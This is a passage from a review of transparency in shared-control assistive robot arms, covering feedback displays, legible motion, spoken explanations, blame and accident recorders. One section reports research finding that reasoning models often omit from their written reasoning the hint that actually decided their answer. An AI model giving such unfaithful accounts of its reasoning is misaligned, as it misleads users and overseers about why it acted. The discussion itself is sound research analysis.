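Observability corresponds roughly to level 1 of the SAT model and predictability to level 3. Directability has no counterpart in the model, although Chen and colleagues say an interface should support it. A perfect SAT display would tell the operator who wants the cup that the robot is going for the bottle, but the operator would still have to push three more times. A directable arm might have a "not this one" button. With two goals on the list, pressing it would set the bottle's probability to zero and the cup's to one, and the robot would change course at once. If the operator wanted the spoon, they would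 reject the bottle and then the cup, and the software could take the empty list as a sign that the real goal was missing from it.

The scheme has less experimental support than the SAT model. Of the 17 experiments on transparency that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, eight used the SAT model, one used Lyons's model and none used this scheme.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) narrows the gap between the two schemes by extending the SAT model to two-way communication. In one of its examples, a machine plans around three constraints and shows them to the operator. The operator, who has intelligence reports that the machine lacks, sees that one constraint is unimportant and tells the machine to ignore it. Level 2 is therefore useful in practice, because an operator needs to know the reasoning behind a plan to repair it, though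 perhaps not just to accept or reject it.

### The same level with different contents

Experiments testing the SAT model have differed in what they include at each level. Bhaskara compared five studies, three of which used the model to define their levels of transparency. All five started with basic information and then added the machine's reasoning, but they differed in what they added next. Mercado and colleagues tested a planner for unmanned vehicles, and their highest level added uncertainty, such as a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed by an unknown amount. In a similar experiment, Stowers and colleagues added predictions after reasoning, such as which vehicle would arrive first, and put uncertainty in a separate level above that. Wright and colleagues, whose software suggested routes for a convoy, added the age of the report behind each suggestion.

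The lowest transparency levels differ between studies too. In another study by Wright and colleagues, the most basic display already coloured each route by the energy or time it would take, which a different designer might have counted as reasoning. Two experiments can therefore both show that "high transparency" helped even though they tested different things.

The model's definitions partly explain this. Chen and colleagues list the history of past performance under both level 2 and level 3. They put limitations such as the likelihood of error at level 3, but Alonso and de la Puente put them at level 2 in their summary of the model. The 82 per cent for the bottle could also fit either level, because it measures uncertainty, which suggests level 3, and is the reason the robot is moving right, which suggests level 2.

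The 2018 paper suggests a reply, although it appeared before some of the reviews that press this objection. It describes the levels as independent kinds of information, and its examples range from a small robot that carries supplies for soldiers to software that plans the defence of a base. The robot's display shows its resource levels and its estimate of what its human teammates are doing, while the planner's display compares vehicles. There is no reason to expect the two displays to have the same contents. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues is also somewhat reassuring, because it finds an overall trend in favour of transparency across studies that built their displays in very different ways.

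The reply is a convincing defence of the model as a checklist. A designer who asks what the wheelchair arm should show at each level will probably think of things they would otherwise have missed, like the list of goals. But the reply does not justify using the levels to compare experiments. If level 3 means a prediction in one study and a statement of uncertainty in another, the average effect of level 3 is of little use to a designer.

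The claim that the levels are independent also needs a kind of experiment that is missing from the review. All 17 studies moved from less information to more, adding each kind on top of the last. That makes it hard to separate the effect of a prediction from that of the reasoning shown with it, and it leaves open whether levels 1 and 3 are enough for an operator in a hurry. (How much to show is a further question, on which the experiments disagree.)

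### Displays for people who are steering

Most of these experiments also put participants in a different position from the user of a wheelchair arm. In six of the 17, participants judged a machine's proposals; in five, they supervised it and stepped in when necessary; and in six, they only watched. About half the studies were military. A commander choosing between two plans can stop and read, but someone sharing control of an arm has to interpret the display while using the joystick, and the estimate it shows can change with every push.

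Several groups have built displays for that situation. Zolotas and Demiris (2018, 2019) used augmented reality, which lays computer graphics over the user's view of the world, to show users of robotic wheelchairs what the shared controller was doing. Brooks and Szafir (2020) showed the robot's intended goal and path. In the cup-and-bottle case, a line to the bottle would warn the operator before the arm moved, so this kind of display covers part of level 3 as well as level 1.

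Zhang, Tron and Khurshid (2021) used touch signals to improve agreement between operator and robot, and Mullen and colleagues (2021) compared touch with augmented reality as ways to communicate the inferred goal. A picture can identify one object among six, which is hard to do with a vibration, but an operator who is looking away can still feel a vibration.

Hoegerman and colleagues (2024) showed users the robot's belief while the robot was still learning. They also changed how the robot updated what it had learned, so any improvement could have come from the display, the new learning method or both.

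Belsare and colleagues review this work and see a similar problem throughout. Each group tested its display together with its own controller, so the results don't show how much the display contributed or whether another kind of display would have worked better. Brooks and Szafir, like Mullen and colleagues, found that richer displays were associated with better usability and predictability, but only within their own systems.

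Belsare and colleagues' own experiment, from 2026, keeps the controller fixed and changes only the feedback. Participants used a game controller to steer a seven-jointed arm, and software inferred the target from their input and from a camera on the arm. There were four kinds of feedback:

- A frame on a tablet's camera image surrounded the object with the highest probability. Once the arm had grasped something, the frame moved to the likeliest place to put it down.
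- A fuller version framed every candidate, labelled it, and added a confidence score and a colour from red (low) to green (high).
- A synthetic voice in the participant's headphones named the inferred object whenever the inference changed.
- A fuller spoken version gave confidence scores, in sentences such as "I am 60 percent confident you want to grasp the bottle".

The brief voice message comes close to the colleague Norman imagined, who speaks up when something changes and is otherwise quiet. But an operator who misses the word "bottle" hears nothing more until the software's choice changes, whereas the frame stays on the screen.

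The fuller spoken version has two further problems. A sentence that covers both objects takes about eight seconds at a normal speaking rate, long enough for several more pushes. The software also mentioned only objects with a confidence above 40 per cent, to keep announcements short. If the scores add up to 100, it can never name more than two objects. In the cup-and-bottle example it would name only the bottle, and the operator would not learn that the robot was also considering the cup.

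Each of the 25 participants tried all four forms of feedback, plain joystick control, and shared control without feedback in two tasks, putting groceries on a shelf and sorting rubbish for recycling. Compared with shared control alone, feedback made the robot's inferred goal match the person's significantly more often and reduced the number of corrections. Since the controller was the same, this is good evidence that telling people the inferred goal helps them steer.

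In both tasks, 88 per cent of participants also preferred one of the four kinds of feedback to none. For shelving, 76 per cent liked a visual display best and 12 per cent liked spoken feedback best. For sorting, the figures were 64 and 24 per cent. These preferences do not show whether the feedback also led people to trust the robot when they should.

The participants came from a university campus and averaged 28 years old. Sessions lasted about 75 minutes. Participants knew which kind of feedback they were getting. Each task specified which objects to pick up, so they had no reason to change their minds halfway. People who depend on an arm every day may have less attention to spare for a second screen. To check the tablet, a user has to look away from the gripper just as it closes on the cup. A headset avoids this by drawing the frame around the cup, but someone who eats with the arm's help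 would have to wear it at every meal.

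## The view that the robot's motion should reveal its aim

People who steer a robot arm are usually looking at it. If the arm approached the bottle by a path it wouldn't take to the cup, the operator could see the robot's guess without a tablet, a headset or spoken messages. Liu and colleagues prefer motion to displays because it needs no extra hardware and doesn't divide the operator's attention between steering and reading.

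When a cup and a bottle stand side by side, the shortest paths to them are nearly the same, so a robot arm that takes the shortest path shows little about which one it is reaching for. To reveal its goal early, the arm has to take a slightly longer path.

### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that moving as people expect can conflict with making the robot's intentions clear. Motion is predictable when it matches what observers expect once they know the goal, and legible when it lets observers who don't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, gave a fuller account and compared the difference to handwriting, since people scrawl in a diary but write more carefully when someone else has to read the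 note.

The mathematics starts from the assumption that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. An efficient path has a low cost C, which could be the path's length. The predictability of a whole path is exp(−C), so each extra unit of cost divides its predictability by about 2.7.

For legibility, the observer has seen only the first part of the path, from the start S to the current point Q, and has to work out the goal G:

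P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−[C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]) · P(G)

V_G(Q) is the cost of the best route from Q to G, and P(G) is how likely G seemed beforehand. The expression in square brackets is the detour the robot has made if G is its goal. A goal is improbable if it would imply a large detour.

Suppose a robot hand starts 40 cm in front of two objects, a cup 4 cm to the left of centre and a bottle 4 cm to the right. (These numbers are invented, and each centimetre of travel adds one unit of cost.) The hand heads straight for the bottle. After 10 cm, it has made no detour if the bottle is the goal, and a detour of only 0.26 cm if the cup is. An observer who initially considered both goals equally likely should now give the bottle a probability of 0.57.

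Suppose the hand instead swings out to a point 5 cm to the right and 9 cm forward. The detour is 1.11 cm for the bottle and 2.38 cm for the cup, and the bottle's probability rises to 0.78. The path is now more legible but less predictable. To someone who already knew the hand was going for the bottle, a path with that detour is a third as probable as the straight one.

Dragan and Srinivasa score the legibility of a path by averaging the probability of the true goal along the way, with more weight on the early part. Their software starts with the direct path and repeatedly bends it to raise the score. The result looks like the exaggeration animators use to make a character's intentions clear, although nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate.

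They tested this on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects that were close together. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and earned more points for earlier correct answers. They averaged 6.75 points for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference was statistically significant but small, with the choice of path explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

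A likely reason is that people differ in how they expect a robot to move. A detour is informative only if the observer knows what the robot would have done otherwise. Other participants rated how well each path matched their expectations, and they rated the direct path higher for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected of HERB, all five described different movements or gave different reasons. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object if it went straight, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

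Exaggeration can also go too far. With two goals, the formula gives higher scores to larger bends, without limit. In a second study, with 297 usable responses, Dragan and Srinivasa compared seven paths for the dot, from straight to extremely bent. Legibility improved up to a moderate bend and then levelled off. They then showed 90 people only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most extreme bend were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate one, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object. The researchers therefore capped the cost of the path.

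### Showing a guess instead of a goal

In these experiments, the observer had to work out the moving figure's goal. In shared autonomy, the operator already knows the goal and wants to find out whether the robot has inferred it correctly. Liu and colleagues describe this as a shift from revealing the robot's own intention to revealing its belief about the user's. The motion should ideally also convey how certain this belief is, since an operator might let go of the joystick only when the certainty is high.

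The change also makes the calculation harder. Dragan and her colleagues could plan a whole path in advance, but an operator may push the joystick at any moment and make such a plan outdated. These pushes also alter the motion that is supposed to reveal the robot's aim.

In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) listed assistive teleoperation among the extensions of the method. In *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) built a shared-control arm that exaggerates its movements for a different purpose, to teach operators how the robot interprets the joystick.

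Their example is a notepad with a marker lying next to it. Most people who want the notepad will point the joystick straight at it. This is weak evidence for the robot, because people who want the marker push in almost the same direction. Aiming at the far side of the notepad, away from the marker, would let the robot identify the goal with fewer pushes. The robot therefore computes which push would most increase its confidence in the goal it has inferred, and moves the arm that way for the operator to copy. To keep the movement useful, the robot limits how much progress the arm may give up. In their experiment, this limit shrank to zero as the arm approached the goal.

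The experiment divided 27 people into three groups. One had ordinary shared control, one also had written advice on how to steer, and one had the exaggerated motion. Participants succeeded if they completed the task with fewer joystick inputs than the overall average. The motion group succeeded significantly more often than the ordinary group at all three object spacings, and more often than the written advice group at the two closer spacings. Motion also worked better than written advice under a deliberately odd rule, in which small side-to-side movements meant "open the drawer" and larger ones meant "reach for the soup can".

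What participants learned barely carried over to a new arrangement of objects. The robot's confidence in their goal was only 2 to 4 per cent higher than before the training, whichever method they had used. Jonnavittula and Losey point out that the robot gave no help in that part of the study, so people may have seen no reason to exaggerate.

Eight of the nine people in the motion group adapted after one or two attempts. The ninth kept pushing in the opposite direction to cancel the robot's guidance. The researchers meant the detour as a lesson, but this participant apparently saw it as interference. The researchers suggest adding written instructions for such people, which would lose some of the simplicity that makes motion attractive.

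### How the robot chooses each move

The robot in Liu and colleagues' system exaggerates its motion to show operators which goal it has inferred, so that they can let go if the goal is right or correct it if not. Liu and colleagues call this the first use of legibility in shared autonomy. That claim is too broad given the earlier work, but their experiments address a new question.

The robot already has a model of how a person would steer towards each goal, which it uses to interpret the joystick. It now applies the same model to its own possible moves. For each move a, it computes how probable that move would be as a push from someone who wanted the inferred goal, and from someone who wanted a rival goal. The legibility score L compares the inferred goal with the likeliest rival:

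L(a) = log P(a | inferred goal) − log P(a | likeliest rival)

A score near zero means the move is about equally typical of both goals. A high score means it is much more typical of the inferred goal, and a negative score means it is more typical of the rival goal.

The robot also has to make progress, so a second score, Q, is minus the distance that would remain to the inferred goal after the move. The robot picks the move with the highest value of

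λL + Q

where the designer chooses λ to set how much legibility matters. With λ = 0 the system is ordinary shared control.

Suppose the robot has inferred that the operator wants the bottle, and it is comparing a direct move with one that curves away from the cup. The numbers are again invented.

| | Direct move | Curved move |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the operator wants the bottle | 0.40 | 0.50 |
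| Probability if the operator wants the cup | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Legibility L | 0.13 | 1.61 |
| Progress Q | −10.0 | −10.5 |
| Total with λ = 0 | −10.0 | −10.5 |
| Total with λ = 1 | −9.87 | −8.89 |

As λ rises from 0 to 1, the better choice changes from the direct move to the curved move at about 0.34, where the extra legibility just makes up for the lost progress.

The curved move wins because someone who wanted the cup would be so unlikely to make it. The 0.50 in the table is too high for the steering model that Liu and colleagues use, in which a move that makes less progress towards the bottle can't be more typical of someone who wants it. But with 0.30 instead, the curved move would still win at λ = 1, by −9.40 to −9.87.

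The robot repeats this calculation 30 times a second. It considers only directions within a cone around the direct line, which limits the exaggeration much as Dragan and Srinivasa's cap does. It then blends the chosen move with the operator's push. With the settings in the experiments, the robot's share is

α = 0.4 + 0.4 × c × n

Here c is the robot's confidence in the goal it has inferred, which rises from 0 when that goal has a probability of 0.6 to 1 when the probability is 1. The other factor, n, is nearness. In a workspace 1,000 pixels across, n is 0 when the goal is more than 800 pixels away and reaches 1 at 100 pixels. If the inferred goal has a probability of 0.9 and is 275 pixels away, c and n are both 0.75 and the robot's share is 0.625. While the operator is pushing, the share stays between 0.4 and 0.8.

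The direction of the movement shows the operator which goal the robot has inferred. Its strength is only a rough guide to the robot's confidence, because it also depends on the distance to the goal. A fairly confident robot close to the goal can pull as hard as a fully confident one farther away.

Blending also makes the robot's aim harder to see in the arm's motion. Suppose the operator pushes straight ahead while the robot's own command, at the same speed, points 30 degrees to the right. If the robot's share is 0.4, the arm heads only 12 degrees to the right, compared with 24 degrees if the share is 0.8. The bend is therefore hardest to see at the beginning, when the robot's share is small and the operator would have the most time to act on it. This is also the part of the movement that Dragan and Srinivasa's score weights most heavily and in which Jonnavittula and Losey's robot exaggerates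 most.

Liu and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that telling goals apart matters most when the robot is near them. This makes sense when the robot has guessed the right goal and needs to finish a precise grasp. If it has guessed wrong, an operator who learns this late has more to undo. Operators can see the robot's command alone by letting go of the joystick, which gives the robot full control, but this is a risky way to check its guess when the arm is holding a full cup.

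### A dot on a screen and an arm on a table

Liu and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation. Twenty people used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two targets, which were only about two degrees apart as seen from the starting point. Each person completed five trials at each of three settings, in random order and without knowing which setting was in use. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and participants reported whether they thought the robot had understood their intention and which target they thought it had inferred.

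With ordinary shared control (λ = 0), participants named the inferred target correctly in 54 per cent of trials, little better than chance. This rose to 96 per cent with λ = 5 and 99 per cent with λ = 10. The proportion of trials in which they felt understood rose from 38 per cent to the same 96 and 99 per cent. The researchers also report that participants pushed the joystick 47 per cent less.

These effects are large, and nobody had told the participants what the bends meant. The task favours the method, because the researchers placed the targets so that direct motion would reveal almost nothing about the robot's aim. Legible motion could add little when objects are far apart.

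The physical experiment used an arm with six joints and two small boxes 8 cm apart. Fifteen people each completed five reaches with λ = 0 and five with λ = 1. Effort fell by 27 per cent, but the average reach took 12 per cent longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). Liu and colleagues think that users with motor impairments would accept an extra second in exchange for less effort. That is plausible, but the study does not report testing the method on such users.

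The saving in effort may also be smaller than it looks. In the simulation, the researchers measured effort as the average size of the push over a trial. If they measured it the same way for the arm, a longer trial with the same total pushing would score as less effort. Multiplying the average push by the average duration gives a reduction of about 18 per cent, which is still worth having for someone who tires easily.

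In the physical experiment, the researchers did not test whether people knew which box the robot had inferred, because stopping the arm halfway through to ask them would have disrupted the interaction and might have been unsafe. The drop in effort fits their explanation that people saw the robot had inferred the right box and let it take over, but is indirect evidence for it.

Liu and colleagues asked for ratings out of ten after each reach. With legible motion, the average rating for the intuitiveness of the robot's behaviour rose from 5.1 to 8.3, and the average for how well person and robot collaborated rose from 5.3 to 8.2. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.926. The researchers conclude that perceived understanding is "the primary driver of collaborative experience".

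The correlation doesn't show that intuitive motion improves collaboration. The same person gave both ratings at the same moment, and someone who had just enjoyed an easy reach would probably score it highly on both. The correlation would be just as strong if good collaboration made the motion seem intuitive, or if a third factor, such as having less to do, raised both scores.

The simulation is another reason for doubt. When λ went from 5 to 10, the average intuitiveness rating rose from 6.7 to 8.4, but the collaboration rating stayed at about 7. Some participants found the strongest setting too assertive and preferred the gentler one, even though it was slightly less clear. This finding is more useful to designers than the correlation, because it suggests that λ should be no larger than people need. In the simulation, λ = 5 already produced nearly all the gain in understanding.

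How much exaggeration people need may change with practice. Hagenow and colleagues note that most experiments on shared control last less than an hour, while people would live with a real assistive robot for months or years. A regular user might learn to read a very slight bend in the arm's path, or lose patience with an arm that takes a longer route at every meal.

### Wrong guesses and crowded tables

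Legible motion is meant partly to help operators notice the robot's mistakes sooner. The experiments barely test this, because the robot made hardly any mistakes. With λ = 10, participants must have both felt understood and named the inferred target correctly in at least 98 of the 100 trials. People who feel understood presumably think that the robot has picked their own target, so the robot must have been right almost every time. The simulation does show that people can recognise a correct guess.

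Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test confident wrong guesses, and that legible motion could make such a guess more obvious but also harder to resist. Suppose the operator wants the cup, but the robot wrongly infers the bottle. To make its guess clear, the robot bends its path away from the cup, the most likely alternative. This takes the arm farther from the cup than an ordinary arm would have gone, so the operator may notice the mistake earlier and still have more to correct.

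Whether the earlier warning is worth the larger detour depends on how quickly people react and how well they correct the robot. Little is known about how well they correct it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites evidence that legible motion can prompt more informative feedback, but describes its finer effects on the nature and quality of that feedback as largely unexplored.

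The robot uses one model of how the operator steers both to interpret the operator's pushes and to choose moves the operator should find clear, so a flawed model would impair both. For example, if a user with a tremor steers very differently from what the model predicts, the robot is more likely to misjudge what the user wants, and its moves may also be harder for that user to read.

Crowded tables are another problem, and Liu and colleagues did not test them, as both their experiments had only two targets. Dragan and Srinivasa found that when three objects stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because a bend to either side suggests that the robot is reaching for a neighbour. The most legible motion may then be hardly clearer than ordinary motion. Objects one behind the other are also difficult, since a swing to the side fits both equally well. A frame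 on a screen, by contrast, can easily pick out the middle object of three.

Legible motion can also increase the risk of a collision. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the legible path passes much closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because moving on that side best shows which of two goals the robot is heading for. If the obstacle were a candle or a full glass, this would be a serious risk to take for clarity.

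Legible motion also gives the arm another reason to leave the path the operator expects. If the arm swings to the right, that might be a signal, a wrong guess or a fault. Some people who watched Dragan and Srinivasa's dot thought it was heading for neither object, even though its movement was designed to be clear. A few practice reaches would probably teach most users what the bends in the path mean, though one of Jonnavittula and Losey's nine participants never adapted.

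Even a user who interprets the bends in the robot's path perfectly learns only what the robot has inferred and roughly how sure it is. If the robot chose the bottle because the operator first swung the arm to the right to clear a tray, its path can't show the user that reason.

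## The view that the system should explain its decisions

A user who knows that the arm is heading for the bottle can correct it, and one who also knows why may be able to prevent the same mistake at the next meal. If they learn that swinging the arm around the tray caused the mistake, they can lift the arm over it next time or ask someone to move the tray. If the system only shows a frame around the bottle, they might correct the same mistake every day without discovering its cause.

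The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a research programme on explainable AI. Alonso and de la Puente report that DARPA wanted users to be able to find out why a system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds, when it fails, when they can trust it, and how they can correct an error. Only the first question is about a single decision, and an arm that answered it would have to mention the swing to the right. The others are about the arm's general behaviour, and a user could learn the answers before the first meal. For example, the arm guesses badly when objects stand close together, and it can't guess a goal missing from its list.

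The second level of the SAT model also covers reasoning, but the designer decides in advance which reasons to display. A system that explains its decisions can instead answer the question a person has, and it can do so after the arm has stopped.

Explanations can also help people who don't operate the arm. A carer who finds a broken glass may want to know what happened, and so may the engineer who services the arm. Sometimes these people cannot tell whether the user or the robot was in control. *Blame my telepresence robot* raises this problem for robots that let a distant person move around a room and talk to the people in it. When such a robot comes uncomfortably close to someone, the fault may lie with the remote user or with the robot's steering, and the person in the room sees the same movement either way.

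Designers have paid little attention to these different audiences. *Who's in charge here?* (Methnani et al., 2024) surveys research on robots whose level of autonomy can change and finds that most of it does not explicitly consider transparency and explainability. It suggests that designers start by asking who needs an explanation, of what, and for what purpose.

### Turning a route into sentences

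Robots keep logs of what they do, but usually only their developers can read them. *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) describes a way to tell other people where a mobile robot has been. The robot carries objects and accompanies visitors through three connected buildings at Carnegie Mellon University. The listener can adjust the robot's account in three ways.

Abstraction determines the vocabulary. Level 1 uses map coordinates. Level 2 uses distances, angles and times, and level 3 reduces these to left turns, right turns and straight stretches. Level 4 uses the names of rooms, corridors and landmarks. Locality determines whether the account covers the whole route, one building or floor, or the surroundings of a single landmark. Specificity determines the amount of detail, which ranges from one statement about the whole journey, to one for each floor, to a description of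 every stretch.

The software first selects the vocabulary and labels the points on the route with names from the map. It discards whatever lies outside the chosen locality and cuts the rest into segments. Then it fills in a prewritten sentence for each segment and joins the sentences with "then". For a journey from Office 3201 to Office 7416, the most detailed account in everyday words has seven parts and mentions a lift, a bridge and a kitchen. Someone who walked beside the robot and only wants to know how far they went on the 7th floor gets a single sentence: "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

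Rosenthal and her colleagues generated an account for each of the 36 combinations of settings on each of 24 routes, 864 in all. Detailed accounts averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, while the shortest kind averaged between 10 and 18. The settings therefore change the length of the account, but the test had no listeners, so it doesn't show whether the accounts helped anyone understand the robot better.

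The method also describes more than it explains. In one of the paper's examples, an office worker wants to know why the robot was late. The software can report how long the journey took, but it cannot work out what delayed the robot. A subtler problem is that the method treats planned and completed routes alike, and the researchers generated their test accounts from plans. If the robot had left its planned route to avoid a crowd, an account generated this way could still include "I passed the kitchen" when it hadn't.

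In *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, Zhu, Perera and colleagues extended verbalization from corridor navigation to kitchen work, which is closer to what a wheelchair-mounted arm does. They wanted a humanoid robot to describe which tasks it had performed and how.

### Summarising when a controller acts

An account of one journey won't tell a user what the robot will do on later ones. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a method for describing a robot's policy, the rule that determines its action in each situation. Users can ask the robot general questions, such as when it takes a certain action, or targeted ones, such as why it has just failed to take that action.

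The designer first lists yes-or-no conditions, each with a phrase in ordinary language, and names the robot's actions. The software records which conditions hold each time the controller acts. To answer a question about an action, it looks for the shortest combination of conditions that was true when the controller took that action and false when it didn't.

In an invented example, a wheelchair-mounted robot arm has three such conditions: an object is within reach of the gripper, the robot's confidence in its inferred goal is above 0.6, and the operator is pushing the joystick. Of the eight possible combinations, the arm closed its gripper in two, according to the records. An object was within reach and confidence was high in both, but the operator was pushing the joystick in only one. The joystick therefore made no difference, and the software can leave it out of the answer, which becomes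 "I close the gripper when an object is within reach and I am more than 60 per cent sure that you want it."

If the user then asks why the gripper stayed open, the software compares the conditions at that moment with the rule. An object was within reach but confidence was only 0.5, so the answer is "I was not sure enough that you wanted it."

Hayes and Shah present their method as a way for non-experts to find faults, and the example shows how that could work. If the rule had left out the condition about reach, a carer who cannot program could see that the arm might close its gripper when the object was out of reach.

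The method works from behaviour alone, so it can be applied to very different controllers. Hayes and Shah demonstrated it on hand-written rules, a learned table of actions, and a neural network trained by trial and error. But a summary of behaviour may pick out the wrong condition. If every object within reach in the records also happened to be well lit, both conditions would fit the records equally well, and the software could not determine which one mattered. The summary also can't include a condition that the designer left off the list. If the network had learned to respond to shadows and the list didn't include them, the user would get a tidy rule that omitted the real condition.

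### Language models as the channel

Prewritten sentences and fixed lists limit what a user can ask. A large language model could take a question in the user's own words and search the robot's records for an answer. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) presents RONAR, a system of this kind that uses a language model to announce what a robot is doing, analyse its failures, and help a person get it working again.

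A robot's decisions are difficult to explain mostly because its sensors produce too many readings to put into words, and the readings differ in kind and arrive at different rates. Sampling an arm's seven joints 100 times a second produces 126,000 readings in three minutes, not counting camera images, and a user who asks why the arm dropped a spoon needs perhaps two of them.

The researchers report that RONAR outperformed earlier methods and made recovery from failures more efficient. Recovery is a useful measure because it partly tests whether the system's account is true. Someone told that the gripper slipped, when the camera had misjudged the spoon's position, will probably try the wrong remedy. But someone helping a robot after a failure has time to listen, unlike someone in the middle of a shared reach.

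In shared control, language has so far gone mostly from operator to robot. Hagenow and colleagues found language models in only three of the 195 papers they reviewed, all from 2024 or later, and the models were most often used to specify tasks or infer what the operator wanted. Four papers let people control the robot through language. Belsare and colleagues tested spoken feedback from robot to operator, but it gave no reason for the robot's guess, so their results don't show whether reasons would have helped.

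A conversation could combine the two directions. If the arm said "I'm going for the bottle because you swung right", the user could answer "That was to miss the tray", and the system could disregard the swing. This would be more useful than a "not this one" button because it corrects the evidence as well as the conclusion. However, the system could then misunderstand the user's words as well as their movements.

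### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Language models write convincing explanations whether or not they have access to the cause. A model given the camera image and the arm's path might write that the arm went for the bottle because the bottle was the nearest object. This is plausible but would be false if the controller's choice did not depend on distance.

A true reason for a robot's action should be one without which the robot would have acted differently. Suppose the cup and the bottle were equally likely at the start. The swing to the right multiplied the odds of bottle to cup by 9, and the push to the left then halved them to 4.5 to 1, giving the bottle a probability of 0.82. Without the swing, the same push would have put the cup ahead at 2 to 1, and the robot would have helped the operator move left. The swing is therefore a true reason. Moving the bottle slightly farther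 away, so that it was no longer the nearest object, would not have changed the robot's action, so its nearness is not a true reason.

Language models can fail this test. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions for models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. These were written questions, and both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to a current model that controls a robot. The result still shows that orderly reasoning can omit what decided the answer.

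The closest equivalent in robotics is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Some of these models write a short plan before they move, and an operator could easily take the plan for an explanation. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) examined why such plans improve performance. Part of the benefit came from learning to write them, and models trained to do so still outperformed ordinary ones when they moved without writing a plan. A robot can therefore act well without the text that appears to guide it. But models chose better actions when they could draw on the text, so the plan can have some influence. The study measured performance and did not test whether the plans gave operators accurate reasons.

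One reply is that people also give reasons that are not the real causes of what they did, and we still find it useful to ask them. This is true, but we have a lifetime's experience of when to doubt other people. A new user of a robot arm has none, and the arm's voice sounds equally assured whether its account comes from the controller or from guesswork. (Good explanations can also lead people to accept bad advice, which is a problem of trust.)

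A better reply is to restrict the language model. The controller can supply the inferred goal, the probabilities and the effect of each push, and the language model can put them into words without adding other reasons. Designers can then check its sentences against the numbers. This suits much of shared autonomy, because a system that updates a list of goals by Bayes' rule has already calculated the effect of each push. An honest explanation would need little more than the two factors in the example, 9 for the swing and one half for the push.

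The reply is weaker when a neural network produces the movement directly, with no list of goals to read from. Designers can still change the input, such as by removing the bottle from the image, and run the network again to see whether the movement changes. But each test checks only one proposed reason, which somebody has to think of first.

### Who gets the blame

After an accident, an explanation may affect how people judge each other as well as what they know. Kim and Hinds (2006) studied this in *Who Should I Blame?* after observing a delivery robot in a hospital. Their two-by-two experiment varied whether the robot was more or less autonomous and whether it explained its behaviour.

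When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more credit and blame, and gave less of both to themselves and the other participants. When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

The effect of autonomy is worrying because *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* found it even when the autonomous behaviour did not directly contribute to the task. People seem to have judged the robot partly on how independent it looked. A later study, *Attributing Blame to Robots*, had a similar result. NC State reports that participants usually blamed the robot for the error when they were told that it was autonomous and that a person was only monitoring it.

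*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that explainability made no significant difference to people's reactions to an AI system that had caused harm. This is more consistent with Kim and Hinds than it first appears, because in their experiment, too, explanations did not change how much people blamed the robot. The explanations did change how people judged one another. That could matter a good deal in a home or a hospital, where a carer who had no explanation might blame a patient for a spill that the robot caused.

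An inaccurate explanation could also be unfair to someone. If the arm's spoken explanation attributed a spill to the user's tremor when the real cause was a wrong guess about the goal, people might blame the user for the robot's mistake.

### A recorder for robots

Accident investigators shouldn't have to rely on a robot's own explanation of what it did. Winfield and Jirotka's "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots, would store what a robot sensed and did, and its relevant internal states, so that people could establish who was accountable for an accident.

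In shared autonomy, a recording of the movement alone would be nearly useless for working out whether the robot or the operator caused an accident. Suppose an arm drifts right and knocks over a glass. The robot may have outweighed an operator who was pushing left, as in the cup-and-bottle example, or it may have contributed nothing while the operator steered gently into the glass. The recording would show the same movement in both cases, even though the operator was trying to prevent it in the first.

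The recorder therefore needs to store the operator's command, the robot's command, the robot's share and the belief. For an arm that moves in three dimensions and has two candidate goals, each command (the operator's, the robot's and the blend of the two) takes three numbers, the share takes one and the belief takes two probabilities, for a total of 12 numbers per cycle. At 4 bytes per number and 30 cycles per second, that is about 5 megabytes an hour, far less than video.

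The recorder should also store what the interface was showing. An operator who ignored a clear frame around the wrong object is in a different position from one who had no warning. The record would show only what information was available, so an investigator would still have to find out whether the operator had noticed it.

Recording reduces the user's privacy. Anyone who read an assistive arm's log could tell when its owner eats and how badly their hand shakes, so somebody has to decide who may read it. And if a neural network chose the movement, the log may contain all the network's inputs and outputs without making the reason for the movement any clearer.

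### What the standard and the law ask for

The engineering association IEEE began work on a transparency standard as part of its initiative on ethical design. The finished standard, IEEE 7001, sets separate levels of transparency for different groups, including users, the public, certifiers and accident investigators. Separate levels make sense because a log with enough detail for an investigator would be of little help to someone using the system to eat a meal.

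For users, the levels run from 0, which means no transparency, to 5. The examples here are for a wheelchair-mounted arm.

| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information about how the system works and behaves in typical situations | A manual with a warning that the arm may confuse objects that stand close together |
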